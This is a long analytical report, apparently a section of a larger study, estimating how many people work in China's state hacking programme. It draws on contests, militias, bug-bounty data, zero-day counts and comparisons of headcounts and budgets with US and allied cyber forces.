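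The workforce figure allows a rough check on the FBI's estimates. The 55,000 hackers implied by Wray's ratio would be more than half of the people who worked in Chinese cybersecurity in 2019, and the FBI's older total of 180,000 would exceed the entire workforce. The numbers may still be compatible, since the workforce has probably grown and the white paper may leave out soldiers, intelligence officers and linguists.

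The newest edition of the white paper, from September 2026, focuses more on skills. *《网络安全人才实战能力报告—AI赋能篇》发布*, a story by Tan (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, reports that specialists in AI security tend to have little experience and that many employers leave the work to their ordinary security or software teams. The preface, in Beihang University's *2026网络安全行业人才实战能力报告* (2026), describes the problem as no longer only the number of people. It also lists the PLA Cyberspace Force's Information Engineering University among the deputy editors, so the military helped write a study of the civilian workforce it recruits from.

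### Competitions as a recruiting ground

Most Chinese hacking competitions are capture-the-flag contests, in which teams attack or defend simulated systems. They let employers see practical skills that a degree does not prove. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people registered for the first Bay Area Cup, in Guangdong province, in 2025. The 2026 final had 450 contestants, and the organisers handed out internship offers at the event. Another Guangdong contest, the Yangcheng Cup, attracted more than 6,300 teams in its first six years, and 211 of them won prizes.

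*Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, puts average participation in China's top ten national contests at over 11,000 (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025). DeSombre Bernsen, who also analysed the i-Soon leak, found that the government and its main offensive security firms try to recruit directly from these contests. Local militias use contests too. Margin Research reproduces an online chat in which a militia captain advertised one place for a "cyber attacker", and the person he contacted replied that network attack and defence wasn't really their field. The county would test the applicants and send the best to a city competition.

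Contest registrations are a poor measure of how many skilled people there are, because many entrants are beginners and the same people enter several contests. Ten contests with 11,000 participants each would have 110,000 entries, more than the security workforce of 2019. If the average player entered four, there would be only 27,500 players. Chinese rules have effectively barred hackers from competing abroad since 2018, so some of the interest in domestic contests may come from people who did so before.

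### Does China's pipeline "dwarf" America's?

DeSombre Bernsen compared how China and the United States obtain offensive capabilities, especially zero-days. She reviewed earlier research, collected data from CTFtime, a website that tracks hacking contests, and interviewed about 30 people between December 2024 and March 2025. They included executives of hacking firms in the United States and allied countries, current and former officials, and researchers who study China. Many asked to remain anonymous. She discloses that many were current or former colleagues and one was her husband, and cautions that her findings reflect her own biases and are probably only part of the truth.

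One of her main findings is that China's domestic pipeline "dwarfs" the American one. The most direct evidence is the size of the contests. The US Cyber Open, the leading government-sponsored contest in America, has about 2,000 participants, while Chinese contests average over 11,000. She also found that only 21 of the 461 university centres recognised by the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, were certified to train students in cyber operations. Most of the others prepare students for defensive work.

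The contest figures may exaggerate the gap. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a ratio of 5.5 to one is only a modest gap per person. The comparison also leaves out American contests run by universities and companies. CTFtime, a site used mainly in the West, had 16,774 registered American teams in August 2024, more than from any other country, but it probably misses many Chinese teams. The figure of 21 centres shows that American universities concentrate on defence, but its source gives no equivalent number of Chinese courses or graduates.

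"Dwarfs" fairly describes the gap in state-sponsored contests. It is less certain to describe the gap in people who can do offensive work, and it does not account for everyone the American government can draw on. DeSombre Bernsen herself found that American suppliers hire in allied countries, Europe and South America, while China relies mostly on its own citizens. Her interviewees also thought that very few people anywhere regularly produce zero-days, and the number of contest entrants is a poor measure of the size of that group.

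### The militia reserve

The cyber militias are the part of this pool that the PLA has already organised into units. Margin Research's July 2025 study, the first detailed one since 2015, examined 136 of them. It drew examples of militia activity from Chinese military writing, news reports and mobilisation documents, and recorded which employers supplied the members and what the units did. The 136 units are neither a complete count nor a random sample. Local offices can create or disband units at short notice, and units that publicise their work are probably easier to find.

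Squads usually have 10 to 30 people, and larger units combine several squads. If each of the 136 units were a single squad, they would have between 1,360 and 4,080 members in total. The largest known unit has just over 100, so even if all 136 were that big, the total would be about 14,000. Nobody knows how many units are missing from the sample.

Universities and state-owned telecommunications companies have traditionally supplied most members of the militia's cyber units, but private security firms now contribute more than they used to. The units cluster in rich coastal provinces, where the engineers live, and are scarce in Tibet and Xinjiang. They are a small part of the wider militia. In Hantai, a district in Shaanxi province, only 29 of 1,033 militia members had network attack and defence roles. A cyber detachment there planned to take ten people from the local police's internet-monitoring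 team, so adding militia members to Ministry of Public Security (MPS) staff would count those ten twice.

Most of the militias' work is defence and support, such as repairing networks, patching software and maintaining firewalls, so that full-time PLA units can concentrate on attacks. Some units build decoy systems or monitor public opinion, as several did during the COVID-19 pandemic. One telecommunications platoon in Shandong had 16 people, 11 of them equipment repair specialists. Some attack and defence teams could carry out intrusions, but the study does not give the number of members who could do so. Chinese military writers expect militias to help in a conflict over Taiwan.

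Its two main examples are much more capable than a typical unit. The security company Qihoo 360 has run one of them in Beijing since 2020, under active-duty officers, with members from its software and research staff. The unit shares threat warnings with the PLA and lists cyber offence among its tasks. Most members have a degree and a Level 2 computing certificate, which Margin Research takes as a sign of strong technical ability. That seems generous, because the certificate tests a programming language or common office software, and the members' jobs at a security company are better evidence of their skill.

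Antiy, a security company in Harbin, has a unit of more than 100 people. Its members are mostly engineers who analyse malware and respond to intrusions, skills that would also help an attacker. Their main task is protecting important networks in the north-east.

Training and morale are persistent problems. A local mobilisation official complained in a 2010 thesis that student members had little enthusiasm for defence work and soon graduated, so recruiters have since turned to young professionals and junior academics. Employers often resist. In Suzhou, officials struggled to enlist 20 people from a communications firm because it could not easily spare them for ten days of training. Some members have connected personal laptops to sensitive networks, and many areas lack realistic places to practise.

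Margin Research argues that militias can expand the PLA's capacity quickly because their members already have technical skills. This is plausible for the best units, but the others consist largely of people who keep China's telephone and computer networks running, and the country would still need them to do that in a war.

### From graduate to state operator

Skill is the first of several hurdles a graduate has to clear before becoming an operator for the state. The Chinese Ministry of Education's white paper describes graduates as weak in practical work, and only 8 percent of the corporate technology and security managers surveyed thought their teams had all the attack and defence skills they needed. American firms told DeSombre Bernsen that new graduates needed at least another year of training before they could produce a saleable exploit.

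Skilled graduates can choose better-paid private work. Qianxin, the security company that invested in i-Soon, found that applicants in 2021 expected an average of about 14,000 yuan a month, while security companies offered about 13,400. i-Soon paid an estimated average of 5,000 to 8,000. By September 2026, some technology jobs advertised in Guangdong paid 300,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. Patriotism, job security or a weak job market may still persuade some people to accept less.

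Applicants must also pass political vetting. Even militia members need approval from their employer, the police and military officials. The intelligence services are presumably stricter. The PLA also has fitness tests, although DeSombre Bernsen notes that hackers who cannot meet its physical requirements have found that the MSS suits them better. Many recruits will work on defence, surveillance or software development instead of foreign intrusions.

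The table applies these steps to one year's 30,000 graduates. All the percentages are assumptions, and the shares in the last row are the same ones used for the Datong Road building.

| Graduates who... | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the practical skills | 3,000 (10%) | 6,000 (20%) | 9,000 (30%) |
| Then take a job with the state or a contractor | 600 (20%) | 1,800 (30%) | 4,500 (50%) |
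| Then pass vetting | 300 (50%) | 1,260 (70%) | 3,600 (80%) |
| Then become operators | 15 (5%) | 189 (15%) | 1,080 (30%) |

Even in the high case, fewer than 4 percent of graduates become operators. The highest result is 72 times the lowest, so the calculation is not a useful estimate of recruitment. It mainly shows that the starting figure of 30,000 is a poor guide to how many operators are recruited.

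If operators stayed for ten years on average, maintaining the earlier figure of about 21,000, which came from the FBI's ratio, would take about 2,100 new operators a year. That is nearly twice the high case, but it does not disprove the FBI's figure, because the services can also hire computer scientists and self-taught hackers. Some students also avoid most of the hurdles. According to DeSombre Bernsen, military universities and leading engineering schools produce graduates with applied hacking skills, some of whom go straight to the MSS, the PLA or a contractor.

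### What a large pool can and cannot tell

A large pool of skilled people raises the maximum number of hackers China could employ and makes it easier to replace those who leave, but it does not show how many China has now. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 operators and lose 100 a year, but one trains 30,000 security graduates annually and the other 3,000. To double its force in a year, each would need 1,100 recruits, which is less than 4 percent of the first country's graduates and more than a third of the second's. The first could also be much more selective.

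However, China's declared shortage of hundreds of thousands of security workers suggests that its hacking units may struggle to recruit, since they would have to compete for staff with banks, power companies and the rest of the government. There is some evidence of this. In 2021 the industry ministry found plenty of people for basic maintenance and support but too few with advanced skills, the South China Morning Post reported. I-Soon had trouble finding qualified staff, though its low pay was probably part of the reason.

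The size of the shortage is much less certain. Universities and a security company drafted the white paper, and both could benefit from more spending on training. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, lists estimates of the global shortage from 2.8 million to 4.8 million and concludes that nobody knows the exact number. A shortage of 3.27 million in China alone would exceed the lowest of these global figures. MeriTalk reports that ISC2, an international association of security professionals, declined to publish a global estimate in 2025 because its survey respondents considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of staff.

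There are also signs of too many applicants. A Guangdong job fair in April 2026 drew 15,000 people for about 3,800 posts, Southern Metropolis Daily reported, although the posts covered internet and technology work more broadly. A surplus of beginners can exist alongside a shortage of experts, in which case contractors could fill junior jobs cheaply but would struggle to build many good teams.

A national shortage also does not affect every employer equally. The 2,100 recruits a year in the earlier calculation equal only 0.3 percent of the lowest official estimate of the shortage. If the government gave its hacking units first choice of skilled graduates, those units could probably fill their posts, leaving fewer graduates for the companies and local governments that defend Chinese networks.

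## How few people do the most skilled work

A headcount treats a person who finds an unknown flaw in Windows the same as one who tries stolen passwords. In *From World Champions to State Assets*, Benincasa (2024), who studies cyber defence at ETH Zurich, quotes Wray's ratio of 50 to one and argues that it hides how much China relies on a small pool of elite civilian researchers. If he is right, adding thousands of staff would do little to help China get into the best-defended networks, but losing a few dozen of these researchers could make that much harder.

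### Why some of the work is hard

Finding a flaw is only the first step towards an exploit. Bernsen explains that code demonstrating a flaw may only crash the program, and that modern software often forces an intruder to chain several flaws together to get useful access. In her later Atlantic Council study, she found that zero-day exploitation is becoming harder and more expensive. Researchers also find the same flaws independently more often than they used to, so a government can rarely be sure that it alone has an exploit. If another owner uses it carelessly and the software's maker issues a fix, both owners lose it.

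Staying hidden for years takes skill too, although the choice of target helps. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review of zero-days, notes that Chinese groups concentrate on "edge" devices at the boundary of a network, such as routers and security appliances. Most of these devices do not run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers, so a moderately skilled intruder might last longer on a router than an excellent one would on a well-monitored laptop.

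### A quarter of the reports from one person

The best public evidence that few people do the most skilled work comes from bug bounty programmes, through which software makers pay outsiders to report flaws. Benincasa analysed Chinese reports to Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android from 2017 to 2023. Chinese researchers found 27 percent of the flaws reported to the three programmes worldwide. Between 2017 and 2020, teams at the security company Qihoo 360 supplied almost 70 percent of the Chinese reports to Android and 60 percent of those to Microsoft. Qihoo had at least 19 research teams, but only a handful contributed much.

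Some of those teams depended on one or two people. Yuki Chen wrote nearly 70 percent of the reports from Qihoo's leading team on Microsoft products. In 2020 he left with several colleagues to found Cyber Kunlun, and Qihoo's reports to Microsoft fell sharply. The new company supplied over 40 percent of Chinese reports to Microsoft from 2021 to 2023, and Chen wrote over 60 percent of the company's, so he alone wrote about a quarter of all Chinese reports to Microsoft in that period. Qihoo's Android reports also fell after another researcher, Zinuo Han, left in 2019, and those of the phone maker OPPO surged after he joined it.

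These figures cover people who report flaws openly, so they would not include someone who writes exploits in secret for the MSS. A count of reports also gives a minor flaw the same weight as a serious one. Chen and Han stayed in China, so their moves changed which company led the rankings but not necessarily how many flaws the country found. Still, secret research requires the same abilities, which are probably just as unevenly spread among the people who do it. The i-Soon engineer who counted only four or five colleagues able to break into a network described a similar imbalance at a much lower level of skill.

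One case suggests that the pool of skilled people is larger. Pinduoduo, an online retailer, assembled about 100 engineers and product managers to look for flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on users. Not all of them would have been good at it, but the company was evidently able to hire enough people to try.

### The 40 red hackers

*Before Vegas* (Benincasa, 2025) studies the "red hackers" or "Honkers", patriotic hackers who met in online forums from the mid-1990s and attacked foreign websites. Groups such as the Honker Union and the Green Army attracted thousands of users, but according to Benincasa's summary for RUSI, small inner circles did the real technical work. The study follows 40 influential people from these circles over time. Membership figures like the one for SharpWinner's coalition do not separate the inner circle from other users.

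The 40 hackers learned mostly by trial and error, often on real targets, because universities offered few courses. By the late 2000s many groups were breaking up because student members had graduated and needed jobs, and a 2009 law had made unauthorised intrusion a crime. Some of the 40 founded security companies, including NSFOCUS and Knownsec. Others joined existing firms or built security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

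Several of the 40 reappear in state hacking. Wu Haibo and Chen Cheng led i-Soon, and Cai Jingjing heads Integrity Technology Group, the company behind Flax Typhoon. Tan Dailin, Zeng Xiaoyong and Zhou Shuai moved into front companies and became central to groups such as APT41, APT17 and APT27. These six make up 15 percent of the 40, and they are only the examples given in the summary. Many people in state operations knew each other personally, which helps explain why groups that security companies track separately share tools and people.

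Benincasa chose the forty people he studied for their influence, so their number isn't an estimate of how many elite hackers China has. The study was also bound to find them influential, and it can't show whether others would have filled the same roles without them. Their jobs have also changed, and the head of a company with a hundred employees probably spends little time breaking into networks.

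China has also tried to depend less on such people. CyberScoop reports that officials in the 2000s called hackers "the talented few", and that the state later expanded security education and contests. Many newer firms grew out of those contests. RUSI places in this younger generation Zhang Ruidong of NoSugar, which supplied i-Soon with a software flaw.

### Tan Dailin, from student to contractor

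Tan founded a group called Network Crack Program Hacker (NCPH) as a student in Sichuan. *Enemies at The Firewall*, a TIME article by Elegant, describes a dinner with Tan and seven other members, all in their early twenties. It also quotes a campus newspaper on how the army recruited him. In July 2005 the provincial military command found Tan through personal information he had posted online and told him to train for a hacking contest. His team won in September. A month of military training followed. Kozy says it ran for 16 hours a day and included simulated attacks and the design of hacking tools.

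Tan left university in April 2006. Kozy believes that over the next five months he and his colleagues broke into US Defense Department networks for the PLA. The American security company iDefense held NCPH responsible for 35 programs that exploited flaws in Microsoft Office and for the theft of thousands, perhaps millions, of unclassified government documents. It thought the group's sponsor, which paid $271 a month, was probably the PLA. The group's members told Elegant that they had not attacked American government systems, and Tan declined to comment on the iDefense reports.

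If iDefense was right, a group of about eight people did all this on a tiny subsidy, although Kozy thinks the PLA also paid salaries and provided lodging. iDefense guessed that hundreds of similar groups existed. Three hundred groups of eight would be only 2,400 people, but there is no evidence that the others were as skilled.

In April 2009 Chinese forums reported that police had arrested Tan for attacking and blackmailing other hacking sites. He faced seven and a half years in prison, but by 2011 he was apparently working for a contractor called Yanlong Tech. Kozy's theory is that the MSS offered him a deal. Tan then set up a fake antivirus company, probably began working for the MSS, and registered several technology firms over the following years.

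In September 2020, American prosecutors charged Tan and Zhang Haoran with 25 counts for allegedly hacking video game companies and stealing in-game currency to resell (Washington Times, 2020). The racketeering case, which involved more than 100 victims, named three other men, all from Chengdu 404. Dawn adds that the indictments did not identify a strong official connection, although one of the three had boasted of MSS protection. The evidence that Tan worked for the MSS therefore seems to come mostly from Kozy and Benincasa.

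Depending on the year, a headcount could have listed Tan as a militia recruit, a PLA contractor, a criminal, an MSS contractor or a company director. Adding up lists from different years would count him several times. A headcount would also understate the influence of his early collaborator Zhao Jibing by counting him as just one person. Kozy identifies Zhao as the developer of PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers that most tracked Chinese groups favoured from 2012 to 2016.

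### About ten known zero-days a year

Zero-day counts measure some of the output of people like these. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw if somebody exploited it maliciously before a fix was public. They combine Google's investigations with outside reports they consider reliable, and attribute a flaw to China when they judge that a Chinese espionage group used it.

| Year | Zero-days exploited by anyone | Attributed to Chinese espionage groups |
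|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 |
| 2024 | 78 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | At least 10 |

Google linked more of the zero-days exploited in 2025 to China than to any other state, but it could not attribute most of them. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, Google attributed 42 of the 90, including 18 to commercial spyware vendors and 15 to state espionage groups. If Chinese groups exploited the same share of the other 48, their total would be about 21. It could be higher, because Chinese groups favour edge devices, where intrusions are especially hard to detect.

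The Chinese zero-day count more than halved in 2024 and then doubled. China's workforce surely did not change in the same way, so the count doesn't track yearly changes in staff. Ten zero-days may also mean fewer than ten working exploits, because an exploit chain can use three or more flaws.

The most skilled group could be small. If China used ten zero-days in a year and each took one researcher a year to develop, ten people could have produced them. If it used 21 and each took five researcher-years, that would require 105 people. Both figures leave out failed research, undetected attacks and exploits that China is saving for later. But even ten times the higher figure, about 1,050 people, would be only about 2 percent of the 55,000 hackers implied by the FBI's ratio. Many of these researchers might not work for the security services. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told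 Cybersecurity Dive that China's zero-day development draws on industry and academia as well as government.

### What competent people can do without zero-days

Most steps in an intrusion require patience more than exceptional skill. Sophos, a British security company, followed a set of intruders it calls Cluster Charlie through a victim's network. They once used stolen credentials and finished searching and collecting data in under 45 minutes. Later they spent months repeating one routine on machine after machine. They installed a web shell, a small script that lets an outsider control a web server, and then downloaded Havoc, a free hacking tool.

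Recorded Future's *RedNovember Targets Government, Defense, and Technology Organizations* describes a Chinese state group that also relies on ready-made products, including Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool, and ExpressVPN, a consumer privacy service. According to the study, attacks on internet-facing devices give Chinese groups footholds in many organisations at once, before they follow up on particular targets. The groups need operators for this follow-up, as with QTFY's scanning.

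Persistence also takes staff time. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that a China-linked group had broken into an Azerbaijani oil and gas company in several waves over about two months, repeatedly exploiting its Microsoft Exchange server. Intruders will probably return if the victim removes them without closing the opening they used.

Ordinary methods work, as i-Soon's phishing and QTFY's Check Point campaign showed. But the Exchange zero-days of 2021 hit many times more victims than the Check Point campaign did, so victim counts don't prove that n-days matter more than zero-days. Ordinary methods are also least effective against organisations that patch quickly and protect their passwords, and these may be the ones an intelligence service most wants to enter.

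### How exploits reach many users

The elite and the larger workforce depend on each other, and the Chinese state has set up several ways to connect them. Since September 2021, organisations doing business in China have had to report zero-days to the authorities within 48 hours. According to Benincasa, the government penalised Alibaba's cloud business that year after one of its engineers found Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software, and reported it to the software's maker but not to the state. Companies also voluntarily submit flaws to a database that the MSS oversees. Its top tier has 29 companies, including Qihoo 360 and Cyber Kunlun, so the ministry has probably seen some of Yuki Chen's work.

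The police have their own way of getting exploits. In leaked chats analysed by Bernsen, i-Soon's founders said the MPS obtained demonstration code from the Tianfu Cup and gave it to Jiangsu's provincial police, who passed it to their Wuxi city branch. Larger provincial offices either hand out hacking tools or ask city branches for lists of targets. Asking for targets lets a few people keep control of a valuable exploit while many offices benefit from it.

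Exploits also spread between services. Kozy found that the groups using the 2021 Exchange exploit included two with suspected PLA ties and two with known or suspected MSS ties. He takes this as a hint of an internal sharing network. He also suspects that Chinese companies abused a Microsoft programme that warns security firms about flaws up to a week before a fix is released. A leak from that programme could have reached several groups without cooperation between the PLA and the MSS.

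Charrier and colleagues see more Chinese groups using the same flaws soon after disclosure, and infer that the groups have become faster at writing and sharing exploits. Some groups may instead write their own, since anyone can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The same review describes a 2025 campaign in which Chinese operators stole intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code. Researchers could search that code for new flaws, so the operators who use exploits can also help produce new ones.

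### When doubling the operators changes little

A hypothetical service has 100 operators, who can each carry out ten intrusions a year, and researchers who produce five exploits a year. Each exploit works 20 times against hardened targets before defenders notice and fix the flaw, but 1,000 times against poorly patched ones. The number of intrusions is the lower of what the exploits allow and what the operators can carry out.

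| | Hardened targets | Poorly patched targets |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions the exploits allow | 100 | 5,000 |
| Intrusions the operators can handle | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual intrusions | 100 | 1,000 |
| After doubling the operators | 100 | 2,000 |
| After doubling the exploits | 200 | 1,000 |

Another 100 operators would not increase the service's output against hardened targets, but a few more good researchers could double it. Those researchers would add nothing against poorly patched targets. The service could also raise its exploit supply by automating the search for flaws or by making each exploit last longer. DeSombre Bernsen found that China makes exploits last longer by putting more resources into each one and continuing to use it as an n-day, after the flaw is publicly known. If each exploit worked 40 times against hardened targets instead of 20, that would have the same effect as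 doubling the number of exploits.

A real service would attack both hardened and easier targets. Ten of the 100 operators could carry out all 100 intrusions against hardened targets, leaving the other 90 to carry out 900 against easier ones. With 200 operators, the total would rise from 1,000 intrusions to 2,000, but the number against hardened targets would still be 100.

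## Comparing China's numbers with American and allied services

People who compare China's hackers with America's own, rather than with FBI investigators, usually give a ratio of ten to one. Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber policy, used it in May 2026 in Breaking Defense's *In cyber race against China, CYBERCOM bets on ‘quality over quantity’* (2026). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, repeated it a few weeks later at the launch of a study on creating a separate military service for cyber operations. In the event's transcript, FDD's *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), he attributes the ratio to "most estimates" without naming any.

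### Where ten to one came from

The ratio probably comes from the 2022 report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. As The Washington Times (2022) quoted it, the PLA had as many as 60,000 troops supporting cyberwarfare missions, ten times the number of operators in the Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out US Cyber Command's main operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) says the force reached its full 133 teams and about 6,200 people in 2018, which gives a ratio of 9.7 to one.

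The 2022 figure covered only the PLA, and The Washington Times reported that the number of MSS cyber staff was unknown. Montgomery's later version includes the MSS. He and Bacon also refer to people doing offensive work, whereas the commission counted troops who "support" cyberwarfare. Adding the MSS should raise the ratio, and leaving out support staff should lower it. People are probably repeating the old ratio, although the two changes could have cancelled out and left a recalculated ratio at ten.

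### What the American figures count

The best American data come from GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit for Congress. The Pentagon had no list of its own cyber staff, so the auditors collected numbers from almost 500 organisations. At the end of 2024, 434 of these conducted cyberspace operations, with 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors.

Most of those people do not hack. The Air Force alone had 20,046 people in communications squadrons that run military networks. GAO also left some people out of the total, such as the sailors who run networks aboard ships, who fill more than 3,000 posts.

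GAO counted 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors at Cyber Command and the units aligned with it. Of these, 5,113 staff and 87 contractors were in the Cyber Mission Force teams. The figure for the teams is lower than the 2018 figure of 6,200, even though the Pentagon has had permission since 2022 to add up to 14 teams. This may be because GAO counted only filled posts.

Even the 5,113 include teams that defend military networks and teams that provide analysis and planning. If half were defenders, about 2,560 people would be left for offensive work, including support staff.

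The PLA's 60,000 is almost the same as the Pentagon's 60,763, which covers all its cyber staff, but ten times the size of the Cyber Mission Force. Treating the two countries as equal probably understates China's relative size, because "supporting cyberwarfare" sounds narrower than the Pentagon's category, which includes people who keep an air base's email running. But the ten-to-one ratio is probably too high, since it compares Chinese troops in unspecified supporting roles with a small, selected part of the American workforce.

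### The NSA, Britain and Australia

GAO's total also leaves out most of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does its own hacking. The American intelligence budget for fiscal year 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked, listed about 35,000 people in the codebreaking programme that covers the NSA and its military partners. The figure is old, and some of those military staff may also belong to units that GAO counted.

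Parliamentary reports from the early 2020s put the staff of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, at about 7,000, some of whom defend British networks. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the armed forces run together, carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. It began work in 2020 and aimed to grow to about 3,000 people by 2030. Some of its staff come from GCHQ, so adding the two figures would count them twice. In 2022 Australia announced a ten-year plan to add 1,900 posts to the existing staff of its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate.

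The table shows these figures beside the Chinese ones from earlier sections. An empty cell means the count has no separate number for that category.

| Organisation and date | All staff in the count | Offensive operators | Defenders and network staff | Signals intelligence staff | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Mission Force teams, 2024 | 5,113 | | | | 87 |
| US Cyber Command and aligned units, 2024 | 14,542 | | | | 6,285 |
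| All Pentagon cyber organisations, 2024 | 60,763 | | At least 20,046 | | 9,501 |
| NSA and military codebreakers, fiscal 2013 | | | | About 35,000 | |
| GCHQ, early 2020s | About 7,000 | | | | |
| UK National Cyber Force, target for 2030 | About 3,000 | | | | |
| PLA cyber troops, 2022 | Up to 60,000 | | | | |
| PLA Third Department, estimates from 2000 and 2011 | | | | 20,000–130,000 | |
| Hackers implied by the FBI's ratio, 2023 | 38,000–83,000 | | | | |
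| Chinese contractors' hacking staff, calculated from i-Soon | | | | | 210–85,000 |

Bacon and Montgomery compared the two countries' offensive operators, but the column for offensive operators is empty for both. They may have seen classified figures. The public figures do not support any ratio of operators.

Contractor counts are also often broader for China than for the United States. GAO counted contractors who work inside military units, but not the staff of American companies that find software flaws or build hacking tools and sell them to the government. Estimates for China often include the employees of companies like i-Soon, which did similar work from their own offices.

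### Is China's programme bigger than all the others combined?

As FBI director, Wray told Congress that China's hacking programme is bigger than those of all other major nations combined. Taken literally, his claim counts the United States among those nations. Given his job, he may have meant only countries that hack America, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, which would make the claim much easier to believe.

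Wray's claim could still be literally true if "program" means the people who hack foreign networks and their support staff. The FBI's ratio implies that China has roughly 55,000 of them. The United States has about 8,600 if we count the whole Cyber Mission Force, although some of it is defensive, and assume that a tenth of the 35,000 codebreakers work on hacking. Britain's planned 3,000 bring the total to about 11,600. For the claim to be false, Russia, Israel, France, India, Iran and the rest would need more than 43,000 between them, or about 37,000 if the American count also includes every contractor who works for Cyber Command. A few large countries could perhaps reach that number, but the claim is at least plausible.

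The claim looks much weaker if "program" means everyone in cyber operations or signals intelligence. The Pentagon's cyber staff and contractors, plus the codebreakers counted in 2013, add up to about 105,000, or somewhat fewer if the counts overlap. The American total alone would be nearly twice the 55,000. China's total would also have to grow, though nobody outside knows by how much. Adding the PLA's 60,000 cyber troops to the Third Department's 130,000 would make 190,000, but the PLA's cyber units inherited much of that department, so many people would appear in both figures. China might exceed everyone else combined if its total were 190,000, but it would not exceed the United States if the total were 60,000 or 80,000.

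Another way to test Wray's claim is to count known operations. EuRepoC lists 240 attacks from China and 158 from Russia, so by this measure the claim would hold only if all other major nations, including Western ones, together accounted for no more than 81. Such databases probably miss the Western services' operations more often.

So Wray's claim depends on a narrow definition of hacking staff and on the rough figure of 55,000. The American count depends most on how many NSA staff are included. If half of the NSA's 35,000 staff worked on hacking instead of a tenth, the American total would rise from 8,600 to about 22,600.

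### Why budgets are harder to compare

Cyber Command publishes far more about its budget than any Chinese service, yet accurate figures for fiscal year 2027 differ by a factor of up to about 40, depending on what they include. Breaking Defense reports a request of $103.8 million for the command's "cyber operations". The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $2.2 billion for the command's operations and for expanding its offensive capabilities. The Congressional Research Service gives $4.1 billion for the whole command.

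The $4.1 billion is part of a $7.7 billion request for all military cyberspace operations. Some of the other $3.6 billion goes to the NSA, but most of the agency's money is in the classified intelligence budget. GAO cites a broader figure of $14.5 billion for 2025, which adds cybersecurity and research.

There is no comparable public total for China. Its spending on hacking is spread across the PLA, the central ministries and local bureaus. Even a researcher who found every contract would have to convert yuan into dollars, and the choice of conversion method can change the total more than tenfold.

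A hypothetical provincial bureau that spent 10 million yuan a year on hackers' wages could employ 128 people at i-Soon's estimated average pay of 6,500 yuan a month. At the market exchange rate applied to i-Soon's revenue, about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that budget would be $1.4 million. But prices are lower in China, so economists often convert by purchasing power instead, based on what money buys in each country. Assuming, for illustration, that 4 yuan buys as much in China as a dollar does in America, the budget would be worth $2.5 million.

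Neither figure would pay for 128 Americans. Joshua Stiefel, a co-chair of the study on a separate cyber service, told the FDD event that the service would cost $10 billion to $11 billion, made up of the existing $7.7 billion and the personnel costs of 20,000 full-time troops and some part-timers. If the part-timers are ignored, the personnel costs come to $115,000 to $165,000 for each full-time member. The table uses the midpoint, $140,000.

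| How the 10 million yuan are converted | People employed | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 128 | $1.4 million |
| Assumed purchasing power | 128 | $2.5 million |
| Cost of as many Americans, if each Chinese employee earns 78,000 yuan | 128 | $17.9 million |
| Cost of as many Americans, if each Chinese employee earns 500,000 yuan | 20 | $2.8 million |

The third row is somewhat too high, because the American figure probably includes benefits while the Chinese figure covers only pay. It also assumes that an i-Soon employee is as useful as an American military operator. The last row uses a salary from the middle of the range that Guangdong technology firms advertised in 2026. China's wage advantage is therefore largest for ordinary staff and much smaller for the experts who do the hardest work. China has no such advantage when buying servers, foreign software or anything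 else sold at world prices.

The same money employs more people in China than in America. At i-Soon's pay, 55,000 hackers would cost about $600 million a year at the market exchange rate, less than a tenth of the American request of $7.7 billion. Even at 500,000 yuan each, they would cost $3.8 billion, about half the request. These sums leave out China's spending on buildings, equipment and exploits, while the American request includes some spending of this kind. Still, China's program is probably smaller than America's when measured in dollars, which would make Wray's claim false by that measure.

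### What a headcount hides

American agencies can obtain some intelligence without hacking anyone. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026), who heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, calls Section 702 one of Cyber Command's primary sources for identifying cyber threats. The NSA may need only a legal request to get the messages of a foreign official who uses an American email service, while i-Soon would have to break into the account. China can compel its own companies too, but fewer foreign governments use them for email.

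Section 702 does not let the American services use this access to target Americans or anyone inside the United States. The Chinese services, by contrast, also pursue critics at home.

An American headcount leaves out the people whom allies contribute. Cyber Command sends teams to search partner governments' networks for intruders, at the partners' invitation. Rudd told the Senate that the teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries in recent years, including more than two dozen missions in 2025. Each mission can reveal a Chinese or Russian group's tools without the Americans having to hack the group. More than a hundred companies also voluntarily exchange information with the command.

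China has more hackers partly because they do more kinds of work against a longer list of targets. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes spying for commercial advantage as one of the two countries' main disagreements. The United States says it does not steal secrets to help its companies, so it would need no staff for that work, while Chinese groups have spent years hacking manufacturers and technology firms.

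The two sides also seem to differ in how much they mind being caught. In April 2026 the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, Katherine Sutton, told Congress that the Chinese groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon had persisted even after discovery (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* describes a growing use of stealth alongside this brazenness. A service that accepts exposure can use less careful people and spend less time checking each operation. It will need more staff to replace what it loses, but it can do so at low cost.

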